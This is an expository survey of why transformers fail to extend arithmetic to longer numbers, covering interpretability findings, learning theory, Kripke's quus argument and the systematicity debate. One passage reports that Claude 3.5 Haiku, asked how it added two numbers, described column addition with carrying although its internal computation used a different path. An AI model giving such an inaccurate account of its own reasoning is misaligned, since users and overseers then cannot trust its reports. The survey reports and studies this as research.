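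The network could have reproduced the short traces without learning the general rule. The researchers built a binary controller with 14 states that reproduces every trace of numbers up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. In the variant with probabilities as weights, the larger networks were big enough to implement this wrong procedure, yet five of six still reached 5,000 digits. Gradient descent evidently favoured the rule that also works on longer numbers, and the researchers do not yet know why.

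### Learning long addition from answers alone

Some recurrent systems have handled very long sums without being shown the intermediate steps. Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU, from 2015, stores the input in a row of cells and repeatedly updates all of them with the same small learned rule. It was trained on about 200,000 examples with numbers of up to 20 bits and solved random sums of 2,000-bit numbers, 100 times the training length.

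In 2016, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that it failed on long carries and on highly regular inputs. Papazov and colleagues add that only a few random seeds and settings led to success at 2,000 bits, and that every trained model failed on some regular inputs with only a few digits. The random tests missed these failures because they contain few hard cases. In a random binary sum, about half the columns would pass on an incoming carry, so the longest chain in a 2,000-bit sum usually covers about ten columns. A model can solve such a sum without carrying farther than it could in its 20-bit training examples.

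The layout of the sum can make the task much easier. In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) gave small recurrent networks one column at a time, starting with the units. They trained the networks on three-digit sums in bases 3, 4 and 5 and tested them on six-digit ones. Besides the usual carrying rule, they tried unusual ones, some of which are consistent for two-digit numbers but break down at three digits. They conclude that even simple networks can generalise to longer numbers if the layout is right and the carrying rule is simple. However, this layout lines up the digits for the network, so it never has to work out which ones belong in the same column.

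In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, a preprint from November 2026, He and Wu (2027) built a memory by hand and trained only the network that controls it. The controller turns three counters forwards or backwards and makes a record at each step, but it has no access to the counters' values. It can only look up what it recorded the last time a counter showed its current value or a nearby one. To reverse a string, it turns a counter up by one for each symbol it reads and down by one for each symbol it writes, so every lookup finds the right symbol. A string of two symbols already contains every situation that can arise in this procedure.

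The controllers trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols from the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, without worked steps. Of the 30 controller runs that learned the training lengths, 27 also averaged at least 99% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. None of the 19 transformer runs that learned the training lengths reached that average. No controller run learned multiplication, even at the training lengths.

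He and Wu tested whether knowing the position does harm by telling some controllers the number of the current step. On reversal and two other tasks, the trained controllers hardly used this number, and their results on long inputs stayed exact. On modular arithmetic, they came to rely on it, and their accuracy at 500 symbols fell to between 29% and 67%. A signal that keeps taking new values on longer inputs can therefore make a network fail on them, even when the network can learn the rule without that signal.

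The study also varied the training length. Controllers trained on binary additions of up to ten symbols, in total across both numbers, learned a wrong procedure that matched addition on those inputs but failed on longer ones, most often in the higher bits. With training inputs of up to 20 symbols, the wrong procedure almost disappeared, and the controllers solved at least 99.2% of sums of two 100-bit numbers. Longer training examples mostly just raise the length at which plain transformers fail, but they removed most of the controllers' error at every length tested, probably because the controller could not tie its rule to particular positions.

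### What the exact controllers rule out

Gradient descent found the weights of the proved controllers from a few short traces, yet the rules extracted from those weights are correct for numbers of every length. Gradient descent is therefore not limited to fitting patterns in its training data, and it cannot by itself explain why a transformer stops at seven digits.

The grid and the traces helped a great deal, and a critic can argue that they solved the hardest part of the problem. But that argument changes the claim from what gradient descent cannot learn to what a network needs before it can learn it. Those needs also vary between experiments. He and Wu's controllers needed no traces, but they relied on a hand-built memory and were not perfectly accurate on long sums. Lee and colleagues' transformer had no special memory and saw no steps, but it needed another round of training for every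 extra digit. None of these experiments produced an ordinary transformer that can add numbers of any length after learning only from short sums and their answers, without the steps.

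## Studies of the procedures inside trained models

If a model learns shortcuts instead of a general rule, researchers should be able to find those shortcuts inside the network. Papazov and colleagues could turn their small controllers into complete tables of rules. Language models are too large for that, so researchers usually study one part of a calculation at a time.

### Reading and changing activations

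As a transformer processes a sum, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can try to read or change these activations.

Researchers read a network's activations with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some quantity from them, such as the last digit of the answer. If the probe works on new sums, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

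In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and measure the effect on its answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran a model on 226 − 68 but replaced the output of one component with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the replacement makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the calculation. Researchers can also set activations to zero. Interventions provide better evidence of what a model uses than probes do, but only for the problems tested, so they don't show what the same component would do with longer numbers.

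### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, that had no extra training in arithmetic. For Llama3-8B, their main example, they used only numbers and answers from 0 to 1,000, because the model represents each of these as a single token. Besides attention, each layer has a block of neurons that processes each position separately. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

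Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and make the answers that fit it more likely. For 226 − 68, one of them becomes active because the result is between 150 and 180. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second neuron favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours results from 140 to 165. The first two would leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third would leave only 158. No single neuron works out the answer, but each adds a little to the score of the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

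To test this, they sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types and switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training. In every version, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The earliest version tested therefore already relied mainly on the partial rules, and the researchers found no sign of a different method that the model later lost.

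These rules don't necessarily work for longer numbers. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 1,500. Llama3-8B also splits numbers above 1,000 into several tokens, so it needs some way to match the tokens and carry between them. The researchers acknowledge that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

### Numbers as positions on dials

A network can represent a repeating pattern, such as every tenth number ending in 8, by placing numbers around a circle. On a circle with ten marks, 15 is at mark 5 and 93 is at mark 3. Adding the two rotations gives mark 8, which is the last digit of 15 + 93 = 108.

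*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported codes like this in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on sums of numbers up to 260, the model got 99.74% of new sums right. For 15 + 93, some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers of any size that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 2, 5 or 10.

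The circular code came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on addition alone, it learned only the numbers' rough sizes and was less accurate. When they started the new network with the pretrained model's token codes, it got every test sum right. Both versions trained on the same number of sums, so the improvement came from the better starting representation, though only for numbers in the range covered by training.

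Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar code in three models that they had not fine-tuned. They describe each number a by its size and its position on four dials:

code for a = a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the number of marks on the dial. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles. For 15 + 93, this works as follows:

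| Marks on the dial | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Combined angle | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | 3 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | 8 |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | 8 |

Two numbers up to 99 add up to at most 198, so the last row leaves only 8 and 108 as possible sums. Knowing the rough size of the sum is then enough to choose between them.

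The researchers tested the code by replacing a number's real activations with this nine-part description. In GPT-J, one of the three models, the replacement restored about 86% as much of the right answer's score as the real activations did. This is good evidence that the model uses something close to this code. The researchers could not determine exactly how the model combines the angles, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

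Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method an algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues, who studied two of the same models, say the models have no robust algorithm. Much of this disagreement is about wording. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 can be described as a partial rule or as part of a circular code with ten positions. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular codes are part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

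Adding angles is a rule that gives the right last digit for numbers of any size, provided the model can place them on the dial. Getting all the other digits from dials is harder, because neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on a dial with 100 marks but only 0.00036° apart on one with a million. The model could instead process a long number in pieces and carry between them, but a code for single tokens doesn't explain how it would do that. The code can also change with length. In GPT-J it has a sharp break at 100, which the researchers interpret as a separate representation for three-digit numbers.

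### A rough path and an exact one

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths in parallel. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

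When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described ordinary column addition, including carrying the one. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it found the answer.

The stored fact is more general than a memorised answer to 36 + 59. The same pattern of activations appeared when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and the publication year in a journal citation. In the citation, the researchers replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model uses the pattern to choose a last digit even when the text contains no written sum.

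The two paths give the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five. That requires an accuracy of one part in 40 for sums of two-digit numbers, which go up to about 200, and one part in 40 million for sums of eight-digit numbers. Without such precise estimates, a model would need an exact path for every column and a way to carry between them, and it can learn to get every two-digit sum right without developing either.

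### Which digits models learn first

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024, revised January 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues argue that training produces partial rules because models first learn the simplest symbol-to-symbol mappings, those that predict an output digit from the fewest input digits.

Multiplication shows the difference. In 27 × 38, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so two input digits are enough to find it. In 93 × 47, the leading digits give 9 × 4 = 36, which suggests that the answer starts with 3 or 4 (it is 4,371). But the tens digit of 47 × 56 = 2,632 depends on 4 × 6, 7 × 5 and the carry from 7 × 6, which together use all four input digits.

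The researchers fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was U-shaped across the digits of the answer. It was above 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, in the middle of the longer products. The shape was the same with 6,480 training examples as with 64,800. To see whether simple mappings from a few input digits could explain it, the researchers calculated how often such mappings would give each output digit correctly, and the results formed a similar U.

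Deng and colleagues also changed the multiplication rule. In one version, every answer was four times the true product, so 13 × 10 became 520. The models' accuracy on the altered rules was within four percentage points of their accuracy on real multiplication. The researchers take this as a sign that the models learn patterns of symbols. But a system that could learn general rules from examples should also learn "multiply, then multiply by four", so the result fits both explanations.

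The U shape is also ambiguous because the researchers observed only the models' answers. A network that had partly learned the correct procedure would also make more errors on the middle digits, since they combine the most products and carries.

### Four-digit multiplication from the inside

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of small transformers that succeeded and others that failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers. They trained the models from scratch on 80,800 examples, with every number written units digit first.

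Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. For column k of the answer, counting the units as column 0:

column total = sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The digit to write and the carry follow from this total as in addition, except that the carry can be larger than 1.

For 47 × 56, the first total is 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The second is 24 + 35 + 4 = 63, so we write 3 and carry 6. The third is 20 + 6 = 26, which gives 6 and a carry of 2, and the answer is 2,632. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns have more to combine:

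| Answer digit, from the right | Products in its column | Products that can affect it | Result of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | learned early |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | learned early |
| 3rd | 3 | 6 | learned later |
| 4th | 4 | 10 | not learned |
| 5th | 3 | 13 | not learned |
| 6th | 2 | 15 | not learned |
| 7th | 1 | 16 | not learned |
| 8th | 0 | 16 | learned early |

All 16 products can affect the eighth digit, but the leading digits of the two numbers usually come close to settling it.

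With standard training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got less than 1% of the products completely right, and a 12-layer network did no better, although both got about 80% of the individual digits right. The two-layer network learned the task when the researchers changed the training. In one version, the examples at first included written steps, as in a scratchpad, and the researchers removed eight tokens of these steps in each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. This network had to carry out the steps internally, and it got 100% of new products right.

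The network's first layer finds pairs of digits to multiply and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for each answer digit. For the third digit, these include a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. At the position of b₂, one attention head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another attends to a₀ and b₂. When the network later produces the third digit, the second layer attends to that position and a few others. The network also represents the ten digits as the corners of two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, which is a circular code with periods of 2 and 5.

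The researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the network with standard training, the middle answer digits did not depend correctly on the earlier input digits. A probe also read the column totals much more accurately from the successful network.

Bai and colleagues concluded that standard training gets stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss, before the network has learned to combine distant digits. To test this, they trained another network without any written steps but added a second loss, which measured how accurately the column totals could be read from its attention heads. This network reached 99% accuracy. The result is strong evidence about what the failed network lacked, but the second loss used the correct column totals, so the network had help with the hardest part of the calculation.

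The study doesn't show that standard training always fails at this length. The researchers mention an earlier fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95%. They also didn't test any network on numbers longer than four digits.

### A different layout

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependency, the need to combine digits that are far apart in the text. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026), Wei replied that the distance comes from writing the problem as a single line and processing it in one pass.

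Wei writes the two numbers in binary along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its two bits. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells contain a 1. Values on the same diagonal belong to the same column of the answer. Moving the values along the diagonals and adding them gives 1, 2 and 1, starting from the units, and carrying turns these into 1001, which is 9. At every step, each cell needs only its neighbours' values.

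A network with 321 weights learned this local rule from numbers of two to six bits. It applied the rule repeatedly and made no mistakes on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, in tests of 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. But the setup made the task much easier. The grid already contained all the products, so the network only had to move and add them, and its training examples showed the correct next state of the grid at random points in the calculation. The network also rounded every value to a whole number after each step, which stopped small errors from building up.

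Small transformers with the same grid and training learned the single step perfectly, but when they had to repeat it on longer numbers, their accuracy fell to zero. Wei attributes this to attention, whose weights must add up to one and therefore spread differently over a larger grid. The new layout worked only with a network that suited it.

The two studies are more compatible than Wei's title suggests. Wei accepts that the dependency is real when a transformer reads the problem as a line of text, the case Bai and colleagues examined. The grid shows that the difficulty isn't inherent in multiplication, but it doesn't make multiplication any easier for a standard language model.

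### Readable digits and longer sums

If a model fails because it represents numbers badly, a better representation should help it with longer sums. Barman and colleagues tested this by probing two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one plain and one with an added numerical signal. They used numbers from 0 to 999 and tried to read remainders of the sum just before the model wrote its answer.

| Remainder after division by | Guessing | Plain model | With numerical signal |
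|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| 10 (the last digit) | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| 100 (the last two digits) | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The signal made the last digit of the sum much easier to read, but the model with the signal still failed on most sums just beyond its training length.

The probe used only short numbers, so it doesn't show whether the last digit was still readable in the sums that failed. The plain model solved most sums within its training length, so it must have had the last digit in some form by the time it wrote that digit. The 12.7% therefore shows only that the probe couldn't read the digit at the point tested.

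### Whether a shortcut explains the failure

A shortcut explains a failure if it predicts the errors on longer numbers and removing it eliminates them. In a tiny model, Shintani found a carry-copying shortcut that meets both conditions for the hundreds digit. But most complete answers were still wrong after its removal, so it explains only the errors in that digit.

The studies of larger models used short numbers, mostly ones that fit into a single token. They explain how a model gets these right, but not why it fails on longer ones. To explain that, researchers would have to follow the same components as the numbers grow past the training length.

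A model can also fail on longer numbers without using a shortcut, because a correct procedure can be tied to a fixed number of digits. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained an accurate model for six-digit addition and worked out the algorithms inside it. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which learned subtraction and reused the copied parts for both tasks. The successful network in Bai and colleagues' study combines the right products, but it stores each one at a particular position in the text, and four-digit training gives it no position for the products of a fifth digit.

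Finding a shortcut in a model also doesn't explain why the model didn't progress beyond it. The two accounts of multiplication differ on this. Deng and colleagues expect a model to move on to mappings with more input digits as training continues, gradually improving its accuracy on the middle digits. Bai and colleagues expect it to get stuck, and their standard network was no more accurate after 60 passes through the data than after 13. The larger model that reached 95% shows that getting stuck isn't inevitable, but it differed in both size and training data, so it's unclear which made the difference.

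## What a finite set of examples can determine

Some trained models rely on partial rules, and others follow a correct procedure that is tied to a fixed number of digits. The most general explanation is that the training examples rule out neither. Any finite set of sums is consistent with addition, but also with infinitely many other functions.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about addition in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. As Barman and colleagues retell it, suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you may always have meant a different function, quus:

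- x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

If you have only ever added numbers below 57, your past answers fit addition, but they fit Kripke's "quus" function equally well. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Your past answers therefore don't show that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is wrong.

Quus looks contrived, but a version based on length, which we can call capped addition, is simple. It cuts each number off after its sixth digit and adds what is left. For numbers of up to six digits, it is the same as ordinary addition. For 12,345,678 + 11,111,111, it gives 123,456 + 111,111 = 234,567 instead of 23,456,789. The models that Zhou, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on sums of up to ten digits tended to make this kind of error, with the cut after the tenth digit.

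A model that computes capped addition can therefore match one that computes addition on every six-digit sum, with no errors and the same very low loss. Because the loss is already so low, gradient descent alone would change either model very little. Other parts of the training method, such as weight decay, might favour one of them, but that difference would come from the method rather than the examples.

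Capped addition is only one of the functions that match addition on shorter numbers. There are 99 trillion ordered pairs in which at least one number has seven digits and neither has more. If each pair can have any answer of up to eight digits, the number of such functions is a 1 followed by 792 trillion zeros, and only one of them gives the correct sum for every pair.

Kripke went further and asked what fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "plus". His sceptic claims that there is none. There is less room for doubt with a trained network, because its weights fix an output for every sum that fits into its input, and a researcher can run it on eight-digit numbers. The remaining question is why training on short sums should produce one of these functions and not another.

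### What a low average error guarantees

Learning theory does offer guarantees about new examples. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, explain that the usual ones limit the average error:

average error = sum over all inputs x of (probability of x) × (error on x)

Suppose a learner sees n random examples and picks a linear classifier, a simple yes-or-no rule with d inputs, that fits them all. Its average error is then at most a constant times d log(n/δ) / n, except with a small probability δ that the examples were misleading. This bound shrinks as n grows, whatever distribution the examples come from.

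But the new examples must come from that same distribution. With a training length of six, every eight-digit sum has probability zero, so getting one wrong adds nothing to the average error. A model that computes capped addition therefore has an average error of zero even though it fails every eight-digit sum.

Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. György and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of binary numbers. One answers yes if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other only if it is greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random 50-bit numbers happens about once in a quadrillion pairs. A learner needs on the order of 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring its average error below 1%, but hundreds of trillions to determine which rule is correct.

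This follows from a general theorem in the same paper. Let p be the probability that a random example separates two rules. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every learner fails to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time. This is because the learner sees the same data in both cases if no example separates the rules.

### Gold's theorem

A theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 is sometimes taken to show that examples of inputs and outputs can never be enough. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, restate it with its conditions:

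- The learner is an algorithm. After each example it guesses a program for the unknown function.
- The unknown function can be any function that some program computes for every input.
- Each example is an input with its correct output. Every possible input turns up eventually, but the order can be anything.
- The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on a correct program for good. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded.

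Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every function in this class. For any given learner, we can build a computable function on which it goes wrong infinitely often. We answer 0 to one input after another until the learner's latest guess predicts 0 for the next input. This must happen eventually, or the learner would fail on the function that stays 0 from then on. We then make the next answer 1, so that the guess is wrong, and repeat the process.

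The theorem is about a single learner that must learn every computable function, so it doesn't show that addition is unlearnable. A program that always guesses "addition" learns addition without looking at any examples. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that the difficulty disappears if the functions have a known kind of limit on their running time. All functions computable in polynomial time, including addition, can be learned from inputs and outputs alone. The learner in their proof tries programs in order of size and keeps the first one that fits the examples, which would take far too long in practice.

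Gold's condition that every input eventually appears matters more here. A training set that stops at six digits violates it, however long training lasts. Papazov and Flammarion allow for restricted inputs, but they then count a learner as successful if it is right on those inputs, so a learner that sees only six-digit sums and settles on capped addition would succeed.

Gold's theorem doesn't apply to traces of a calculation because they show how long the calculation takes. Without that information, a learner trying out programs can't always tell whether a program that hasn't answered yet is slow or will run forever. Papazov and Flammarion prove that even a rough upper limit on the number of steps solves this problem. A full trace also shows every step, so the learner only has to find the finite table of rules that produced it.

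Papazov and Flammarion show that even with traces, no computable formula gives, for every machine, an upper limit on the amount of data needed to identify it. A learner may have seen enough data, but no general method can calculate in advance how much it will need.

### Exact learning as the goal

György and colleagues argue that reasoning needs a different goal from a low average error. They call it exact learning, a term that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988:

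worst error = the largest error on any valid input

For capped addition, the average error over six-digit sums is 0, but the worst error over all sums is 1, the maximum. The paper argues that anyone who wants reliable deduction should aim to reduce the worst error, and that ordinary training aims to reduce only the average. It cites a 2023 result by Van den Broeck as evidence that the two goals can conflict. He started with a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly, and found that further training on examples of that problem could destroy the solution.

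Part of the difficulty comes from how general these learners are. If we swap the two numbers in a comparison and also swap "yes" and "no", the rule "greater than or equal" turns into "greater". A network that starts with no bias toward either input or either answer therefore has no bias toward either rule, and only examples with equal numbers can distinguish the two. György and colleagues prove that this makes exact learning slow for such networks, and say that a similar result holds for transformers.

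Far fewer examples may be needed if they are well chosen. For one standard way of training linear classifiers, at most 2d + 2 chosen examples are enough to determine any target rule exactly, where d is the number of input dimensions. For two 50-bit numbers, that is 202 examples, compared with hundreds of trillions of random ones. But someone has to know the rule to choose them, and the right set depends on the learner.

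György and colleagues also trained a transformer on logic puzzles with the reasoning written out. It scored 100% on the kind of puzzle it was trained on and 99.9% on puzzles generated in another way. This is a large improvement over earlier models trained only on answers, which failed to transfer between the two kinds, but it is still not exact.

The paper answers several objections, including that developers may reach exactness anyway by adding data wherever their models fail. György and colleagues accept that this is possible but think a clear goal would speed it up. They also address the objection that nobody can check every input, since there are about 10³⁰ possible pairs of 50-bit numbers alone. They reply that a goal can guide research even without a complete test for it.

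The worst error can be almost the same for very different failures, a weakness they don't discuss. A system that follows the right procedure but gets one digit in a million wrong will almost certainly fail on a billion-digit sum, so its worst error is close to 1, as it is for capped addition. Exact learning is a reasonable requirement for a calculator, but we can't use it to judge whether a model has learned the rule.

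### The failure as one of rule-following

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. The training data corresponds to a person's past sums, and if a model has learned something like quus, we would expect its accuracy to collapse just beyond the training length. They also argue that a test on somewhat longer sums only adds more finite evidence, so a good score there doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule.

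Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that a model has a disposition to add, which covers sums it has never seen, but the sceptic can ask how we know that it isn't a disposition to quadd. Another appeals to learning in the limit, where a learner accepts a general statement as true until the first counterexample. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes the words keep the same meaning as the examples grow, which is what the sceptic disputes.

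Kripke answered that a community settles what counts as correct by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues think this separates people from models, because a speaker takes part in a continuing practice while a model at test time faces a fixed list of questions. But they concede that the practice doesn't reveal what ability lets anyone follow the rule. The practice therefore can't explain why one learner adds eight-digit numbers and another doesn't.

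One of their experiments suggests that models also fail for reasons other than undetermined rules. They gave pretrained models a column-by-column addition procedure in the prompt and asked for every intermediate state, so the models didn't have to infer the rule from examples. Qwen3-32B still fell from 90% of sums correct at 5 digits to 39% at 35. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate per digit as in the five-digit sums, accuracy at 35 digits would be about 48%, so unreliable execution may explain much of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero, compared with the 25% expected under the same assumption. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers came with a correct set of intermediate states.

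### The systematicity debate

The argument that neural networks learn examples rather than rules is much older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this link between abilities systematicity. A system that builds sentences from symbols is systematic by default, since the same parts and the same relation produce both sentences, but a neural network might be able to represent the first sentence and not the second.

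Gary Marcus made a related argument in 1998 by training a network to copy binary numbers but showing it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly and got odd ones wrong, because it had learned always to write 0 in the last place. The network learned each output place separately, so practice at copying a 1 in other places didn't help. Similarly, a language model that has never had to fill in a seventh column may not be able to apply what it learned from the first six.

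In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument was about explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but denied that the design of neural networks explains why people always do. Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, agreed that getting systematicity from a network takes considerable ingenuity. He rejected their conclusion, though, and proposed a way for a network to represent the parts of a sentence and their roles.

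Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave a more recent reply in 2023. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, in which made-up words stand for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times". Given a few examples of a new language, the model could interpret new combinations of that language's words, and Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met the challenge.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the same model on 100 random strings. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. The model had been trained only on operations that produce two to eight discs. It could learn a word meaning "repeat eight times", though less reliably than words for smaller numbers, but it couldn't learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When they retrained a version without operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn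 those either. Jelassi and colleagues found the same pattern in multiplication, where a network trained on even lengths failed at the odd lengths in between.

A defender can answer that networks need to be only as systematic as people, who also make mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that people's lapses come from circumstances such as distraction, and that imitating human performance was never the challenge. They strongly suspect that people would do better on their new strings, but didn't test anyone. Their results are good evidence against one model and one training method, but can't settle what neural networks in general can learn.

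Symbolic systems can also implement capped addition, with one more instruction than addition, so their contrast with neural networks is less sharp than it first appears. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly concede that someone can design a symbolic system for sentences that leaves out certain combinations, but only by adding a special restriction. A preference for avoiding extra restrictions therefore favours the general rule, and a neural network could in principle have that preference too.

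### Every learner faces the same gap

The main objection to this argument is that it also applies to learners that succeed. People learn addition from a finite number of sums, and no such set of sums rules out quus. The controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning* learned exact addition from short traces, which don't rule it out either. If the gap between examples and rules were enough to cause failure, all of these learners would fail.

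Even within the training length, the examples don't determine the answers to new sums, because countless functions fit every training sum but give wrong answers to other six-digit ones. SmolLM-135M nevertheless got most new sums right at familiar lengths. The examples leave the answers undetermined at both six and eight digits, so that fact alone can't explain why the model succeeds at six digits and fails at eight.

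In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 additions and subtractions of single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero appeared only as the last digit of multi-digit answers like this one. The models then couldn't handle problems that contained zero as a number. When the researchers withheld another digit in the same way, the models had no such trouble. The examples leave the missing digit's meaning equally open in both cases, so the difference must come from how the models extend what they have learned and from what is special about zero.

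A learner's preferences can make a finite set of examples enough to determine the rule. For example, a machine might read a sum one column at a time from the units, with the digits already in pairs, and remember only which of a few states it is in. Such a machine needs two states to add, one for each value of the carry. Papazov and Flammarion include a standard result that if two such machines, with n and m states, ever give different outputs, they do so on some input of at most n + m − 1 symbols. A machine with at most two states that differs from addition must therefore do so within three columns. A machine that adds correctly for six columns and then writes only zeros needs 12 states, because it also has to keep track of the column.

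A learner that always chose the smallest machine that fits its examples would thus get addition right at every length once it had been trained on all the sums of up to three digits. One that favored separate rules for separate columns could fit the same sums just as perfectly and still fail at the fourth digit. Transformers must therefore fail because of which fitting rules they tend to learn, and that depends on their design and training.

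Barman and colleagues nearly say this when they describe the inductive bias from Abacus-style positions as "doing most of the work". Their description doesn't explain why the plain model had a worse bias.

### What more data can rule out

Whether more training data helps depends on where a wrong rule differs from addition, though people sometimes use the argument to claim that more data can't help. The table gives rough calculations for three wrong rules, with random sums of numbers below a million as training data.

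| Wrong rule | Share of training sums that contradict it | Sums needed, on average, to meet one |
|---|---|---|
| Add each column and ignore all carries | about 97% | 1 |
| Lose a carry that should travel from the units to the sixth column | about 1 in 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Capped addition | none | no number is enough |

More examples are useful against the second rule. A set of 1,000 sums would probably contain no counterexample, while 50,000 would contain about two. For capped addition, p in György and colleagues' theorem is zero, so the number of examples needed has no upper limit. (They state the theorem for yes-or-no answers, but the reasoning is the same for sums.)

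A single eight-digit sum, however, is enough to rule out capped addition. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Training on 10,000 examples without zero was not enough, but tens or hundreds of examples with zero then improved their models substantially. Whatever the maximum length of the training examples, some rules fit all of them and fail on slightly longer numbers. Eight-digit examples, for instance, don't exclude a rule that first fails at nine digits.

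Extra short sums can still help a learner with longer ones. If the learner that chooses the smallest machine first saw only sums without carries, it would settle on adding without carrying, which needs only one state. More sums of the same length would force it to give up that rule, and its next choices would lead it to one that works at every length. The extra examples would rule out a simpler wrong rule that the learner had chosen over addition, though they would not contradict any rule that fails only on long numbers.

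No number of short sums can guarantee that a learner will extend addition correctly to longer numbers, but more of them may help if the learner already tends to learn general rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether transformers do. When Yang and colleagues trained theirs on ten times as many short strings, the set of languages in which the models failed on longer strings did not change.

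## Theories of what transformers can express and learn

Many rules fit the same short sums, and a transformer's design and training determine which one it learns. Theorists distinguish between the functions a model can compute with some setting of its weights (expressivity) and those it learns when trained on finite data (learnability). A transformer trained on short sums will add numbers of every length only if one setting of its weights works for all lengths and gradient descent finds such a setting.

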